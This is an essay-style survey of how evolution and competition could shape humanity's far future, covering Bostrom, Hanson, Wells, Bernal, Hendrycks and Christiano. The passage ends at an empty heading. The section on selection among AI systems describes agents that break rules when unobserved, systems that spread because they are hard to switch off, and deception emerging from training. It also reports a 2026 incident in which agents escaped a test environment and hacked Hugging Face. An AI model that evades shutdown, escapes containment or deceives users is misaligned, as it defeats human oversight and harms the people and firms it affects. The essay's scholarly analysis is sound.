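# Utopia, posthuman divergence or loss of value: what evolution implies for humanity's long-run future

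## Three descriptions of the long-run future

The long-run future of humanity means what will become of human beings, and of their biological or artificial descendants, over thousands or millions of years. Some writers describe it as a utopia, in which life is far better than it has ever been. Others describe posthuman divergence, in which humanity's descendants spread out into many kinds of mind, most of them unlike ours. Others describe a loss of value, in which the things that make life worth living disappear while civilisation, or something that grew out of it, continues and perhaps expands. Evolutionary theory bears on all three because each is a claim about how lineages change over a very long time, which is what the theory explains.

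Nick Bostrom's *The Future of Humanity* (2009) gives a reason to doubt that people will simply stay as they are. It sorts possible futures into four families: extinction, repeated collapse and recovery, a plateau not far above the present level, and a posthuman condition. Repeated collapse requires civilisation to keep swinging within a narrow band of development. If each cycle carries some chance of leaving that band, upwards or downwards, and that chance does not shrink towards zero fast enough, the pattern eventually ends with probability one. Bostrom considers a plateau somewhat more likely to last, since a very stable political system with strong powers of surveillance might deliberately prevent further change. But a plateau also becomes less likely as the period lengthens. The argument does not establish when the change would come or whether it would be welcome.

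### Two scales

The three descriptions concern both how much future minds will differ from ours and how good their existence will be. "Utopia" and "loss of value" are opposite claims about how good the future will be. "Posthuman divergence" is a claim only about difference, so a posthuman future could be a utopia or a disaster, as could a future full of people much like us.

A good and familiar future is the easiest to picture. Bostrom sketches one in a chapter of his book *Deep Utopia*. According to Hammerton's (2024) review, machines in this future do virtually all paid work, and people have built a culture of leisure around the arts, sport, nature, food and conversation. A visitor from today would recognise the inhabitants as human.

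*Letter from Utopia* (Bostrom, 2008) describes an alien but good future. In it, a possible future self urges present-day humans to defeat ageing and disease, enlarge the mind beyond any human genius, and raise well-being far above its present ceiling. The letter-writer has read every library and experienced human life in many forms, and admits to having no words for most of what followed. The letter is fiction, so the writer's happiness proves nothing. *Transhumanist Values* (Bostrom, 2005) gives the underlying argument. Chimpanzees lack the mental equipment to understand human ambitions, philosophy or friendship, and humans probably cannot understand other possible ways of living, some of which may be extremely valuable. The analogy gives us a reason to think that there are goods we cannot now appreciate, but no reason to expect them in any particular strange future, since there may also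 be bad ways of living that we cannot now understand.

Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World* (1932) describes a future that is familiar but bad. Ten world controllers keep a caste society placid with conditioning, promiscuity and a drug. They stunt the lower castes before birth and discourage high art, romantic love and any knowledge of history. Bostrom (2005) points out in *A History of Transhumanist Thought* that nobody in the novel uses technology to increase human capacities, so the inhabitants are ordinary human beings or something less. Most of them are also content, so anyone who considers this future bad must think that something besides contentment matters, and people disagree about what that is.

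The remaining combination is a future that is both alien and bad, in which minds far more capable than ours are productive but enjoy nothing and do nothing for its own sake. Bostrom argued in 2004 that competition could lead to such a future.

Extinction shows why it helps to keep the scales separate. Bostrom notes that *Homo sapiens* could cease to exist either by dying out or by turning into something else. A biologist would record the end of a species in both cases, but only dying out is certain to leave nobody behind whose life could go well.

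### Posthumans and uploads

A posthuman is a descendant or creation of humanity whose capacities or motives lie far outside the present human range. The term includes machines with no human ancestor and does not imply improvement. *Why I want to be a posthuman when I grow up* (Bostrom, 2013) uses a narrower definition: a human being with at least one posthuman capacity, whether in healthspan, cognition or emotion. By that definition, a woman who stays healthy for a thousand years is a posthuman even if she still loves her children and plays the cello. For questions about value, motives matter at least as much as capacities. A being with an ordinary intellect that cared only about copying itself would be further from us than she is.

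An upload is a mind that runs on a computer and is built from a detailed scan of a brain. Nobody has made one. In the procedure Bostrom describes, technicians would first scan a particular brain, perhaps by preserving it, slicing it and passing the slices under an array of microscopes. Software would then reconstruct the network of neurons from the images and combine it with models of how each type of neuron behaves. A powerful computer would run the combined model. If the procedure worked, the upload would have the original person's memories and personality and could live in a robot body or a virtual world.

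Uploads matter for evolution because they could copy themselves as quickly as one copies a large piece of software, perhaps in minutes or hours, and each copy would have all the original's skills from the start. Hardware would limit their numbers. People disagree about whether uploads would be conscious, and Bostrom reports that this includes transhumanists, who favour using technology to overcome human biological limits. The question matters for value because a civilisation of uploads without experiences would contain no happiness, however cheerful they sounded.

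### Evolution beyond genes

Evolution by selection requires variation (members of a population differ from one another), inheritance (new members resemble the ones they came from or copied), and differential multiplication (some types multiply faster than others because of how they differ). Where these conditions hold, the faster-multiplying types make up a growing share of the population. A type's fitness is the rate at which it multiplies relative to its rivals, and the term implies no value judgment.

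Given enough time, even a small fitness advantage lets a new type overtake its rivals. Suppose the new type begins outnumbered a million to one and multiplies one per cent faster than its rivals in each generation. Its numbers relative to theirs grow by a factor of 1.01 each generation, so it draws level when 1.01ⁿ reaches a million, after about 1,400 generations. That would take about 35,000 years for humans, at twenty-five years to a generation, and less than four years for uploads that copied themselves once a day. This calculation assumes that the advantage stays constant and that copies are faithful, neither of which is certain in real populations.

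Genes meet these conditions most clearly, though the conditions are not specific to DNA. Mutation and sexual reproduction produce variation, offspring inherit it, and some organisms leave more offspring than others.

Norms can meet these conditions too. Communities differ in their rules about marriage, work or war, and children and converts learn them through teaching and imitation. A norm can spread because its followers have more children, because their community conquers or outgrows its neighbours, or because outsiders find it attractive. Monastic celibacy has lasted for many centuries through recruitment, although monks who keep the rule leave no children. A norm can therefore spread without helping its followers have more children or making them happier.

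Natural selection describes firms less closely. Firms differ in their routines, the profitable ones open branches and attract imitators, and the unprofitable ones close. But a new manager may change all of a firm's routines in a year, and a rival may copy the wrong feature of a successful company. When advantages are not passed on reliably, they cannot build up, so selection is weak.

Copied software is at the other extreme, with almost perfect inheritance. Copies differ because people edit them and because each one learns after it starts running, and the number of copies depends on who is willing to pay for the computers. People might design all of these variants on purpose. That would change which variants appear and how fast, but the arithmetic would still apply.

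Foresight could do more if someone were able to set the terms on which everyone competes, which is the main reason the literature on the far future discusses singletons so much. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent threats to its own supremacy and to control the major features of its domain. A world dictatorship would qualify, and so would a democratic world republic or a sufficiently powerful machine. Even a moral code could qualify if everyone followed it, enforced it on each other and thereby acted in concert. A singleton might contain as much variety as a liberal democracy. A government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies lay within reach.

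All singletons can solve global coordination problems. Bostrom lists avoiding "undesirable evolutionary pathways" among these, which a singleton could do by deliberately changing what makes a type fit, for instance by taxing or forbidding certain kinds of copying. He thinks it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a singleton. He also warns that a singleton that goes bad has no neighbours that might overtake it, shelter its emigrants or serve as a model for its reformers, as one state among many does.

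### How the idea developed

People hoped for a transformed humanity long before Darwin, but *On the Origin of Species* (1859) made it plausible to see present-day humans as an early stage in a development with no guaranteed outcome. H. G. Wells's *The Time Machine* (1895) was one of the first detailed pictures of where that development might lead. Its traveller reaches the year 802,701 and finds two species descended from humanity, the childlike Eloi above ground and the savage Morlocks below. At first he takes the Eloi for the heirs of a perfected civilisation and reasons that comfort has made them feeble, since their lives no longer require strength or intelligence. Later he discovers that the Morlocks eat them. The novel presents an evolutionary objection to utopia, which is that the qualities people used to build a good life decay once they are no longer needed.

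The British scientists who took up the subject in the 1920s were less gloomy about change and more willing to direct it. J. B. S. Haldane's *Daedalus* (1923) predicted, among other things, that babies would grow in artificial wombs. Haldane has an imaginary future student remark that the psychological effects were "by no means wholly satisfactory". According to the University of Birmingham's *Ectogenesis*, *Daedalus* launched a series of short books about the future.

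In a later essay, *The Last Judgment* (1927), he contrasted comfort with survival. By the year 5,000,000, according to The Star's summary, *Man's Flight from the Earth to Venus*, people live for about 3,000 years and can do practically what they like. Their use of tidal power slowly alters the moon's orbit until the moon breaks up and ends life on Earth. By then, a minority has bred descendants who can stand the heat and thin oxygen of Venus. In a passage quoted by The Spectator (1927), these colonists record that the old human race had "successfully cultivated individual happiness" before fire from heaven destroyed it.

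The crystallographer J. D. Bernal came closest to forecasting the long-run future. He opens *The World, the Flesh & the Devil* (1929) by distinguishing a "future of desire" from a "future of fate", and complains that human reason has never learnt to separate them. He expected people to colonise space and replace most of the body with machinery, and he gave something like this about an even chance. He observed that evolution seldom transforms a whole population; more fish stayed in the sea than ever left it. He therefore thought that a scientific minority of perhaps ten per cent might split off from the rest.

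Bernal acknowledged that science has to recruit talent from the whole population and that scientists feel they belong to humanity like anyone else, but he thought both obstacles would weaken with time. The old mankind would then keep the Earth, happy and prosperous, in what he called a "human zoo" so well managed that its inhabitants would not know they were in one. His forecast contains a familiar future and an alien one side by side, and it is far from obvious how good either is.

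Bernal also raised two problems that later writers have not solved. The first is whether minds that can link together will merge into a single intelligence or form many separate ones that develop differently and come into conflict. He leaned towards many, because of the distances in space. The second is that if people change as they get what they want, they will then want something else, so the finished programme may look pointless to us. He doubted that an educated Athenian would have seen our civilisation as a worthy result of his own efforts.

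Part of this tradition led to eugenics. Bostrom records that American authorities forcibly sterilised some 64,000 people between 1907 and 1963, and that Nazi murders in the name of heredity discredited the whole movement. After the war, people who hoped for a better humanity looked more to technology than to central plans. The word "transhumanism", in its modern sense, appears to come from the biologist Julian Huxley, Aldous's brother, who proposed it in 1957 for the belief that the species could transcend itself. He described this as "man remaining man, but transcending himself", which suggests a change that would leave humans relatively familiar.

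In *Mind Children* (1988), Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, describes intelligent machines as humanity's descendants, produced by our culture rather than our genes. He expects them to outgrow and displace us, and sees this as a continuation of the human story. Others might accept the same forecast but see it as the end of that story, so the disagreement is about value.

Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024) supposes that humanity has come safely through the technological, moral and political difficulties of advanced AI, and asks what would be left to live for. Machines would take people's jobs, but the greater problem is that even private effort would become redundant in what Hammerton describes as a "post-instrumental" society. Tiny machines would exercise the body during sleep, and brain edits would replace study. Bostrom is fairly hopeful about such lives because they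 could be full of pleasure and beauty, machines could set people absorbing challenges, and a person can love and appreciate the good without having produced it. Hammerton finds this suggestive but incomplete, because the book never settles how much pleasure would make up for how much lost meaning.

A "plastic utopia" goes further than the post-instrumental society. The Independent explains that people there can reshape anything they like, including their own bodies and mental states. Arena Magazine's *a solved world*, another review of the book, objects that the inhabitants would not remain *Homo sapiens*, because people who could change would want to, and most would soon be non-biological or otherwise new forms of being. If that is right, utopia and posthuman divergence are the same future, at least while the inhabitants are free to choose what they become, which competition might prevent.

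## How selection could remove what people value

In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), Bostrom describes how competition could remove everything people value while technology and intelligence continue to advance. He argues that human motives do not currently maximise reproduction, and that copyable minds would remove the limits that have kept population from growing faster than the economy. Average income would therefore fall towards subsistence. Competition would then eliminate any trait that uses resources without helping its owner to multiply. Such traits might include consciousness, art and play.

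Bostrom thinks we have no strong reason to believe or disbelieve that evolution leads to this outcome by default. He is arguing against the Panglossian view, the belief that evolution's past record gives good grounds to expect it to lead in desirable directions. For that, he only needs to show that a bad outcome is plausible.

### Motives out of equilibrium

People want sex, and they want to bring up the children they have, but few want as many offspring as possible. A man who did would donate to sperm banks as often as he could, and a woman would donate eggs. Couples in rich countries often have far fewer children than they could support, even though welfare programmes would keep alive any children beyond that number. Bostrom calls this an evolutionary disequilibrium, because human dispositions no longer match the conditions that determine who leaves the most descendants.

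If technology and society stayed as they are, he would expect the mismatch to close. People might evolve a direct desire for descendants or an instinctive aversion to birth control, or a culture that favoured large families might spread before genes had time to change. He cites the Hutterites, an Anabaptist sect that opposes birth control, whose women had nine children on average. He also cites a study of Western women in which those with a university education had 35 per cent lower fitness than those with less than seven years of schooling. These figures show that family size varies greatly with belief and education, but they don't establish that the differences would last for hundreds of generations, since children can leave a strict sect and the sect can relax its rules.

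### Copying and falling income

Average income rises only when the economy grows faster than the population. The economist Thomas Malthus argued around 1800 that such gains could not last for the working class, because better-paid workers would have more surviving children, who would compete for work and push wages down again. Bostrom thinks the last two centuries, which seem to refute Malthus, are an exception that arose because people want a limited number of children and humans reproduce slowly. A couple can produce about one child a year, and the child needs about fifteen years to reach sexual maturity.

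Uploads would face no such delay. If an upload and each of its copies made one new copy every day, there would be more than a billion of them after thirty days. No economy could keep up, and a government that guaranteed every copy a minimum income would soon go bankrupt. This could happen even if most uploads did not want to copy themselves. Bostrom assumes that at least some people alive today would copy themselves freely if they could, and their copies would presumably share that inclination.

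Copies would multiply until one more could earn only enough to pay for its hardware and energy. That income is subsistence for an upload, though it need not involve hunger or cold.

Expansion into space would only postpone this. Suppose a civilisation spreads in all directions at the speed of light, through space that contains the same amount of matter everywhere. After *t* years it holds a sphere with a radius of *t* light years. The volume of the sphere is proportional to *t*³, and the civilisation gains new territory at a rate proportional to *t*². A population that grows at a constant rate *r* multiplies as e^(*rt*), so resources per head are proportional to

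*t*³ × e^(−*rt*).

This quantity rises until *t* = 3/*r* and falls after that. With population growth of 1 per cent a year, resources per head peak after 300 years. They fall to about 3 per cent of the peak by year 1,000 and about 0.001 per cent by year 2,000. For uploads that doubled once a year, the peak would come after a little more than four years, at about the time the first ships reached the nearest star. Real ships would be slower than light and would mostly cross empty space, so resources per head would be lower still.

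### How a small difference in growth changes the population

Bostrom uses the term "eudaemonic agents" for conscious beings that spend some of their resources on activities worth having for their own sake. A fitness maximiser spends everything on its own growth or copying. Suppose that both types earn 3 per cent on their resources in each period. The maximisers reinvest all of it and grow at 3 per cent. The eudaemonic agents spend a third of their earnings on music, friendship and the like, and grow at 2 per cent. If *p* is the maximisers' share of all resources, then after *t* periods

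*p*ₜ / (1 − *p*ₜ) = [*p*₀ / (1 − *p*₀)] × (1.03 / 1.02)ᵗ.

The left-hand side is the ratio of the maximisers' resources to everyone else's. If the maximisers start with 1 per cent, the ratio is 1/99, and when they hold 99 per cent it is 99. It therefore has to grow by a factor of 99², or 9,801:

*t* = ln 9,801 / ln(1.03 / 1.02) ≈ 9.190 / 0.00976 ≈ 942 periods.

The maximisers' share passes half at about period 471. These growth rates are illustrative, and Bostrom gives none. If the eudaemonic agents spent only a sixth of their earnings and grew at 2.5 per cent, the same change would take about twice as long. If they matched the maximisers' growth, as the strategy-stealing assumption implies they could, the shares would never change.

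Over the 942 periods, the eudaemonic agents' resources grow about 126 million-fold, although their share falls from 99 per cent to 1 per cent. Bostrom therefore distinguishes two senses of being outcompeted. The agents might lose their resources to rivals and become extinct, as usually happens when one type of organism outcompetes another. Or they might survive indefinitely, perhaps in undiminished numbers, while their shares of the population and its wealth keep shrinking.

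Bostrom regards the second outcome as a disaster too, because the maximisers would use up space, sunlight and matter that could have supported worthwhile lives. Someone who cares mainly that good lives continue could reasonably disagree. But the second outcome might not last. The calculation assumes that total resources grow more than twelve billion-fold, and once all resources are claimed, one type can gain only what the other loses. The eudaemonic agents would then depend on secure property rights, and Bostrom doubts that they could hold off much richer rivals for ever.

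### The mindless outsourcers

The first of the paper's two futures begins with uploads that buy mental skills. Engineers learn to isolate parts of an uploaded mind, such as the part that does arithmetic, and connect them to parts of other minds. An upload then doesn't need to know arithmetic, because it can rent a specialised module to do its accounts. Other modules choose its words, and eventually a hired executive module examines its goals and manages its affairs. Modules that follow a common standard work together more easily, which gives them an advantage in the market. Some uploads would rather do their own thinking, but they are less efficient and gradually fall behind.

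After enough of this, there may be no complete minds left. The economy might contain modules, alone or in vast colonies, and systems about as complex as a human brain but built quite differently. Bostrom compares them to corporations and parts of a brain. People generally assume that a corporation has no experiences beyond those of its members, and they close one down without regret if it serves nobody. A neurosurgeon who removes a diseased part of a brain does not wrong that part. If the new systems were like these in this respect, the society would be immensely productive but, in Bostrom's word, "uninhabited".

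This future has no one left whose life could go well or badly. Bostrom thinks a conscious mind on silicon would matter as much as one made of neurons, and he objects to this future because its machines are not conscious.

### All work and no fun

In the other future, minds remain conscious but no longer do most of what people now live for. Bostrom lists humour, love, games, art, dancing, conversation, parenting and sport among the things that give human life meaning. People are disposed to do these things because the dispositions were adaptive for their ancestors, but they may not stay adaptive. The fittest minds might do nothing but repetitive, high-intensity work to improve the eighth decimal place of some measure of output.

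How bad this would be depends partly on how the work felt. In *Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?*, a passage from his book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) warns against judging this by imagining oneself in the worker's place. Most people would hate to work constantly and never see their families again, but an employer would choose which minds to copy and would have little reason to choose people who felt that way. According to *Superintelligence 18*, a summary of part of the same book, competition would probably favour people who like work, and copies would be free of some present causes of misery, such as injury. It is uncertain whether happy minds work harder than unhappy ones. The summary adds that it would often be convenient to make a copy for one task and then switch it off, which in a sense would kill a person.

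If the workers enjoyed every minute, a hedonist, who holds that only pleasure and pain matter in themselves, would see little to regret. The disappearance of love, art and curiosity would then be a loss only to people who value them apart from the pleasure they bring. People disagree in the same way about the contented citizens of *Brave New World*.

### Whether display would protect art and play

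Disequilibrium cannot explain why people dance, joke and make music. Humans already did many of these things in the Pleistocene, when their behaviour suited their circumstances much better, so the activities must have been useful to them or at least not very harmful. A common explanation is that these activities advertise qualities that others cannot observe directly. Only a healthy peacock can grow an enormous tail and survive with it, so peahens have evolved to prefer large tails. A good joke or a difficult dance may similarly be evidence of a good brain or a fit body. If advanced minds also needed to advertise such qualities, art, play and perhaps even consciousness might survive among them.

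Bostrom grants that this is hard to rule out and gives three reasons not to rely on it. First, much display in nature exists to attract mates, which uploads would not need because they would reproduce by copying. Second, advanced minds might have more efficient ways to prove their qualities. Lenders today rely more on bank statements than on a borrower's expensive watch, and if an auditor could inspect a mind directly, that mind would not need to compose a symphony to prove its abilities. Finally, an extravagant display need not be worth having. Kwakiutl chiefs in the American Northwest publicly destroyed great quantities of wealth at potlatch ceremonies to outdo each other, and young men join gang fights to prove their courage.

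Bostrom's auditing argument is not decisive. Direct inspection can establish what a mind can do, but people also make jokes and music to win affection, and whether anyone would still seek affection depends on which motives survive. His potlatch example is stronger, because it shows that display could continue indefinitely without preserving anything of value.

### Premises that remain open

If copying is unrestricted and resources are finite, the fall in income follows almost arithmetically. The other premises are unsettled empirical claims. Uploading may never work, and if it does, a singleton or whoever controls the hardware may restrict copying.

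The outsourcing story also works only if minds can be easily split into separate modules. Bostrom acknowledges that an arithmetic module may work well only with a language module made to fit it, in which case the most efficient unit could be about the size of a human mind. He points to the economic literature on why firms exist, which goes back to Ronald Coase's 1937 paper *The Nature of the Firm*. Coase explained that companies do many tasks themselves because finding, negotiating with and supervising outside suppliers costs money. Similar costs would limit how much of itself a mind could profitably contract out, but nobody knows how large they would be.

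It is also uncertain whether the things people value would be a disadvantage in competition. Selection can remove consciousness only if unconscious systems can do the same work with no more resources. If consciousness comes with any process that plans and learns well enough, competition would preserve it as a by-product. Play and friendship may also give minds an advantage by helping them learn new skills and work together. Most humans who ever lived were poor and still sang, so low income alone would not remove such activities.

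### Hanson's kinder judgement

The economist Robin Hanson accepts much of this mechanism but is far less troubled by the result. In *This is the Dream Time*, an essay on his blog Overcoming Bias, he expects distant descendants to spread across space, redesign their minds and bodies, and live near subsistence if they are free to have as many children as they like. Income cannot keep ahead of population for ever. Even if it doubled only once a century, it would grow by a factor of about 10³⁰⁰⁰ in a million years, and the galaxy has only about 10⁷⁰ atoms. Some groups, such as the Hutterites and the Mormons, have much larger families than their neighbours, and he expects such groups to outgrow the economy in the long run.

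Hanson calls the present the "dreamtime" because people are now rich enough to act on false beliefs, and on values that don't help them reproduce, with little harm to themselves. He thinks later generations will have more in common with ancient hunter-gatherers, living near subsistence in a fragmented, slowly changing world and behaving in ways that suit their circumstances. He says these descendants will be "basically happy", but gives no argument for this in the essay. A reader of Overcoming Bias objected to the premise of free fertility, arguing that those in charge restrict reproduction where it causes them problems, so the universe might contain some crowded, poor regions and others where population is under control.

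Hanson worked out one version of this world in *The Age of Em* (2016). "Ems" is his name for uploads, or brain emulations. He supposes that employers copy the few hundred people whose copies are most productive, so most ems descend from them. Wages fall close to the cost of the hardware, ems work for most of their waking hours, and many copies last for only one task. Yet ems still have friends, lovers and jokes, and they live in virtual surroundings without hunger or disease.

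Hanson's picture is gentler than Bostrom's largely because he assumes that people will learn to copy brains before they understand them well enough to redesign them. Whole human minds are then the only kind available, and nobody can remove a sense of humour to save computing power. Bostrom's mindless outsourcers could appear only later, once engineers can take minds apart.

Hanson defended competition more directly on Overcoming Bias in a reply to *Meditations on Moloch*, an essay in which the blogger Scott Alexander fears that competition will eventually force our descendants to give up everything they value. Hanson points out that brains have existed on Earth for at least half a billion years, always under competition, and he judges that their lives have on average been worth living. He expects future people to value reproduction directly and in the abstract, after which they would no longer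 need to change their values to stay competitive. Some present tastes would be lost. For example, if people came to communicate by text and lost interest in sound, music might become a minority pursuit, which he does not find terrible.

If Hanson is right about how good past lives were, history is good evidence that scarcity and competition do not by themselves make life worthless. It is weaker evidence about outsourcing, because no past competitor could copy a mind or remove the parts that gave no competitive advantage. In *Dreamtime Drift*, written for Overcoming Bias almost fifteen years after his original essay, Hanson admits that he had not considered how hard and painful a return to adaptive behaviour might be.

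### Selection among AI systems

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, makes a similar argument that does not depend on uploads. He argues that competition will shape AI systems whatever their designers intend, because these systems will meet the biologist Richard Lewontin's conditions for natural selection, which correspond to variation, inheritance and differential multiplication. He expects AI systems to vary because different users want different things from them. New versions will resemble old ones because developers copy and modify earlier systems or reuse their designs and training data. Some systems will spread faster because they are cheaper or more accurate, and others because they merely appear useful or are hard to switch off.

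Hendrycks imagines companies that tell their AI agents never to break the law, and rivals that tell theirs only to avoid getting caught. The second kind of agent has more options, so it will tend to earn more and attract more imitators. He calls such traits selfish, meaning that they help a system's information spread, often at others' expense. This definition doesn't depend on intentions, so an AI that takes over a person's job often behaves selfishly even if it has no concept of a person. Because the definition is so broad, evidence that a system is selfish in this sense is not by itself evidence that it would seize power.

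Hendrycks's argument that selection will occur is stronger than his argument that it will dominate. He says the open question is how intense the pressure will be, and he expects it to be high if AI systems adapt quickly, if there are many different ones, and if companies or states compete hard. He grants that altruistic systems might turn out to be the fittest, although he thinks this unlikely by default, and that unprecedented coordination could suppress the competition. He argues that competition already erodes safety, citing the move from rule-based programs such as the chess computer Deep Blue, which people could inspect, to neural networks that even their makers do not fully understand. This example shows developers giving up transparency for performance, but not selfish systems displacing unselfish ones.

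Hendrycks also appeals to the Price equation, a general formula for how the average value of a trait changes from one generation to the next:

Δz̄ = Cov(*w*, *z*) / w̄ + E(*w* Δ*z*) / w̄.

Here *z* is how much of the trait an individual has, *w* is how many successors it leaves, and a bar marks an average. The covariance term is positive when individuals with more of the trait leave more successors. The other term, an average weighted by number of successors, measures how the trait changes between an individual and its successors. It is zero for perfect copies. If developers retrained each version of an AI system to be more obedient, the term would be negative for disobedience, which could cancel the advantage of disobedient systems.

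In *The Selfish Machine*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich object that Lewontin's conditions are minimal, and that a process can meet them while differing greatly from evolution in the wild. AI developers borrow ideas from competitors, replace whole designs at once and foresee many of the effects of their changes. Boudry and Friederich compare AI development to the domestication of animals, in which breeders select for docility. A docile animal's genes spread because it is docile, so the genes are "selfish" in the technical sense, but the animal itself is not selfish.

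Hendrycks anticipated the objection that companies' choices are not natural selection. He argues that a company that must match its rivals will select whatever keeps it competitive, so its choices amount to natural selection in practice. Whether he is right depends on what customers and regulators reward. If they reject systems that deceive them, competition favours honesty, at least where they can detect the deception.

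The dispute continued in 2026. In *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, Eörs Szathmáry, co-author of *The Major Transitions in Evolution*, Viktor Müller, who studies the evolution of viruses, and a third author warned of "Evolvable AI" (Quillette, *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral*, 2026). Boudry published a reply, and they answered that deception already emerges from training and that people will have to judge complex systems by their outward behaviour. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry responds that dog breeders judged by outward behaviour for thousands of years. He also argues that a deployed language model gains nothing from successfully deceiving people, because its future copies do not depend on the deception. This argument is less convincing when a product's maker keeps and extends whichever version users prefer, since users may prefer one that misleads them.

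Both sides see a grave danger in AI systems that "go feral", meaning that they reproduce without human supervision, and Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents. He describes current systems as fully domesticated. A reader commenting on his article pointed to the 2026 incident in which agents running OpenAI models broke out of an isolated test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The escape is evidence that supervision can fail. For natural selection to act on escaped systems, they would also have to keep copying themselves, with inherited differences that affected how many copies they made.

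## Whether agents can compete and keep their values

Bostrom's eudaemonic agents lose ground because they spend while their rivals invest, so they might do better to postpone their spending. If agents who spent a third of their earnings reinvested it instead, they would keep their share of all resources, and after 942 periods they would own about 9,800 times as much as they otherwise would. They could then stop competing and spend their resources on music and friendship. They would lose little by waiting if they care about good lives in the distant future as much as good lives now, and if the competition eventually ends.

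The settlement of space might be a race of this kind. Self-replicating probes would spread from star to star and then from galaxy to galaxy. Each probe would need an enormous store of engineering and astronomical data, so an added instruction to create worthwhile lives once the race was over would weigh almost nothing. If the instruction slowed the probes by one part in a trillion, then over ten billion light years they would fall a hundredth of a light year behind rivals without it. That is far less than the distance between neighbouring stars, and chance delays would matter more.

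Even that handicap would be decisive if free territory were unlimited, because the faster probes would eventually get around the slower ones and enclose them. But the universe is expanding, and the most distant galaxies recede too fast for any probe to catch them. Only a finite number of galaxies are within reach, and the race ends when someone has claimed the last one.

### Copying a rival's strategy

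In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano, posting as paulfchristiano (2019), put the idea in a general form. The assumption is about unaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals differ from those of the people it is supposed to serve. It holds that for any strategy such an AI could use to influence the long-run future, a group of humans of similar size has an analogous strategy that would win them a similar amount of flexible influence. They could decide later how to use this influence, which matters because people do not yet know what they want in the long run.

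The name comes from the mathematics of games. In games where an extra move can never hurt, the second player cannot have a strategy that always wins. If such a strategy existed, the first player could make any opening move and then use it too, so both players would be certain to win, which is impossible.

Suppose that unaligned AI controls 1 per cent of the world's resources and humans control the rest. If the humans divide into 99 groups, each as good at gaining influence as the AI, then by symmetry each group should end up with as much as the AI, leaving humans with 99 per cent. Christiano, who credits this argument to Jessica Taylor, thinks it works best for strategies that gather resources, since an aligned AI can make money the same way an unaligned one does and pay it into a different account. It works less well for strategies that depend on numbers. People can gain influence by cooperating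 mainly with others who share their values, and a minority cannot copy a majority that does this, although a majority can copy a minority. The assumption is therefore less reassuring for people whose values are already rare.

More patient agents can also gain influence. If the AI in the example devoted all its resources to long-run influence and humans devoted only a tenth of theirs, the AI would end up with about 9 per cent of the influence. Christiano expects that the AI can gain this advantage only once, and he notes that the majority might recover some of it by taxing savers.

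He concludes that the assumption "isn't really true" but is close enough to the truth to be a useful starting point, and he lists eleven ways it could fail. He thinks the most important is that people might learn to build intelligent machines before they learn to give them chosen goals. If every such machine tried to fill the universe with paperclips, building one would be an excellent strategy only for people who wanted paperclips. Wei Dai, commenting on the post, raised the related problem that people cannot copy a strategy too subtle for them to understand.

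### The cost of staying the same

An agent that waits until the competition is over to pursue its values must still hold those values then. Random copying errors are a minor threat to digital minds, because error-correcting codes can detect and repair them. Redesign is harder to control, because a mind that builds a more capable successor has to check that the successor shares its values. Checking takes time and rules out designs that the mind cannot understand. A rival that was content for any successor to flourish, whatever its values, could skip this check.

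Suppose that a careful agent makes two successors in each generation, and both keep its values. A hasty agent makes three, of which on average 80 per cent keep its values, and those that lose them never regain them. After ten generations the careful agent has 1,024 descendants, all with its values. The hasty agent has 59,049, of which about 6,340, or 11 per cent, share its values. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how an agent that accepts some loss of its values can leave more descendants, including more that share those values. Similarly, Britain's American colonies carried its language and much of its law across a continent, even though Britain lost control of them.

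Too little fidelity also fails, because an agent whose successors share none of its values has not spread them. Selection should therefore favour some intermediate level of fidelity, and the best level probably depends on circumstances. An agent gains more from haste when there is plenty of unclaimed territory or a new kind of mind to build than when every resource has an owner. In the latter case, its unfaithful offspring also compete with its faithful ones. If the best level stays below perfect fidelity, values will continue to vary, and competition will continue to select among them.

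Christiano is fairly relaxed about ordinary changes in values between human generations. Our values exist because earlier generations gave way to later ones, and he takes this as a reason to give way to our successors. He is less comfortable with unprecedented changes, such as genetic engineering that alters what people want.

### Races that nobody wants

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith asks which parts of the problem would remain if AI systems reliably pursued the goals people gave them. He separates labour, the values that direct the labour, and the things valued. When parents hire a guard to protect their children, the guard does the labour, the parents' values direct it, and the children are what is valued. The children do not have to be good at fighting. In the ForeCast interview *Consciousness and Competition*, Carlsmith expects human labour to become a small part of an economy in which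 machines do everything better. But human values could remain competitive if capable machines worked to promote them.

Carlsmith then distinguishes two ways competition could still destroy what people value. One is a negative-sum race, which leaves every participant worse off than some available alternative. For example, two countries that build weapons out of fear of each other would both prefer to keep smaller arsenals and spend the savings on something else. He admits that agreements to avoid such races are hard to reach, but he is optimistic about them in the long run because nobody wants the waste and a more advanced civilisation may be better at making binding commitments.

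Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, gives the most detailed account of such a race in space. In his model, colonists send "seeds" to "oases" such as stars, build up resources there and launch more seeds. Nobody can enforce property rights over an empty oasis, so it belongs to whoever lands first. The average number of successful new colonies per colony at the leading edge is

*G* = *R* / (*C* × *A*),

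where *R* is what the colony has available for seeds when it launches them, *C* is the cost of each seed, and *A* is the number that must set out for one to arrive. If *G* were greater than one, some colonists could launch a little earlier, send fewer seeds and still maintain their numbers. They would pull ahead of the others and become the new leading edge. Selection therefore increases the speed of the frontier until *G* equals one.

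At that speed, a colony might turn everything it had into a trillion seeds, of which one would survive to found another colony. Hanson finds that toughness then becomes extremely valuable. If seeds face a constant risk per light year, halving that risk raises the odds of arrival from one in a trillion to one in a million, so a million tough seeds would found as many colonies, on average, as a trillion plain ones.

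Carlsmith uses this race as a standard example of one that all sides would rather slow down, but that describes only its beginning. Hanson assumes that colonists' values vary or can change, and that selection has had a long time to act on them. Eventually the colonists at the frontier are those whose preferences keep their lineage there, and they may not want to slow down. An agreement to slow down would have to come before then. Hanson (2008) similarly writes that our descendants' behaviour will depend on how strongly they coordinate during a "crucial era". Selection would also have less opportunity to act if settlers crossed space in a few very long journeys. *Burning the Cosmic Commons* describes many short ones, and *Space races*, a paper from the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, contrasts this with long-range settlement, which takes only a few generations and limited resources.

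### Rivals that want to race

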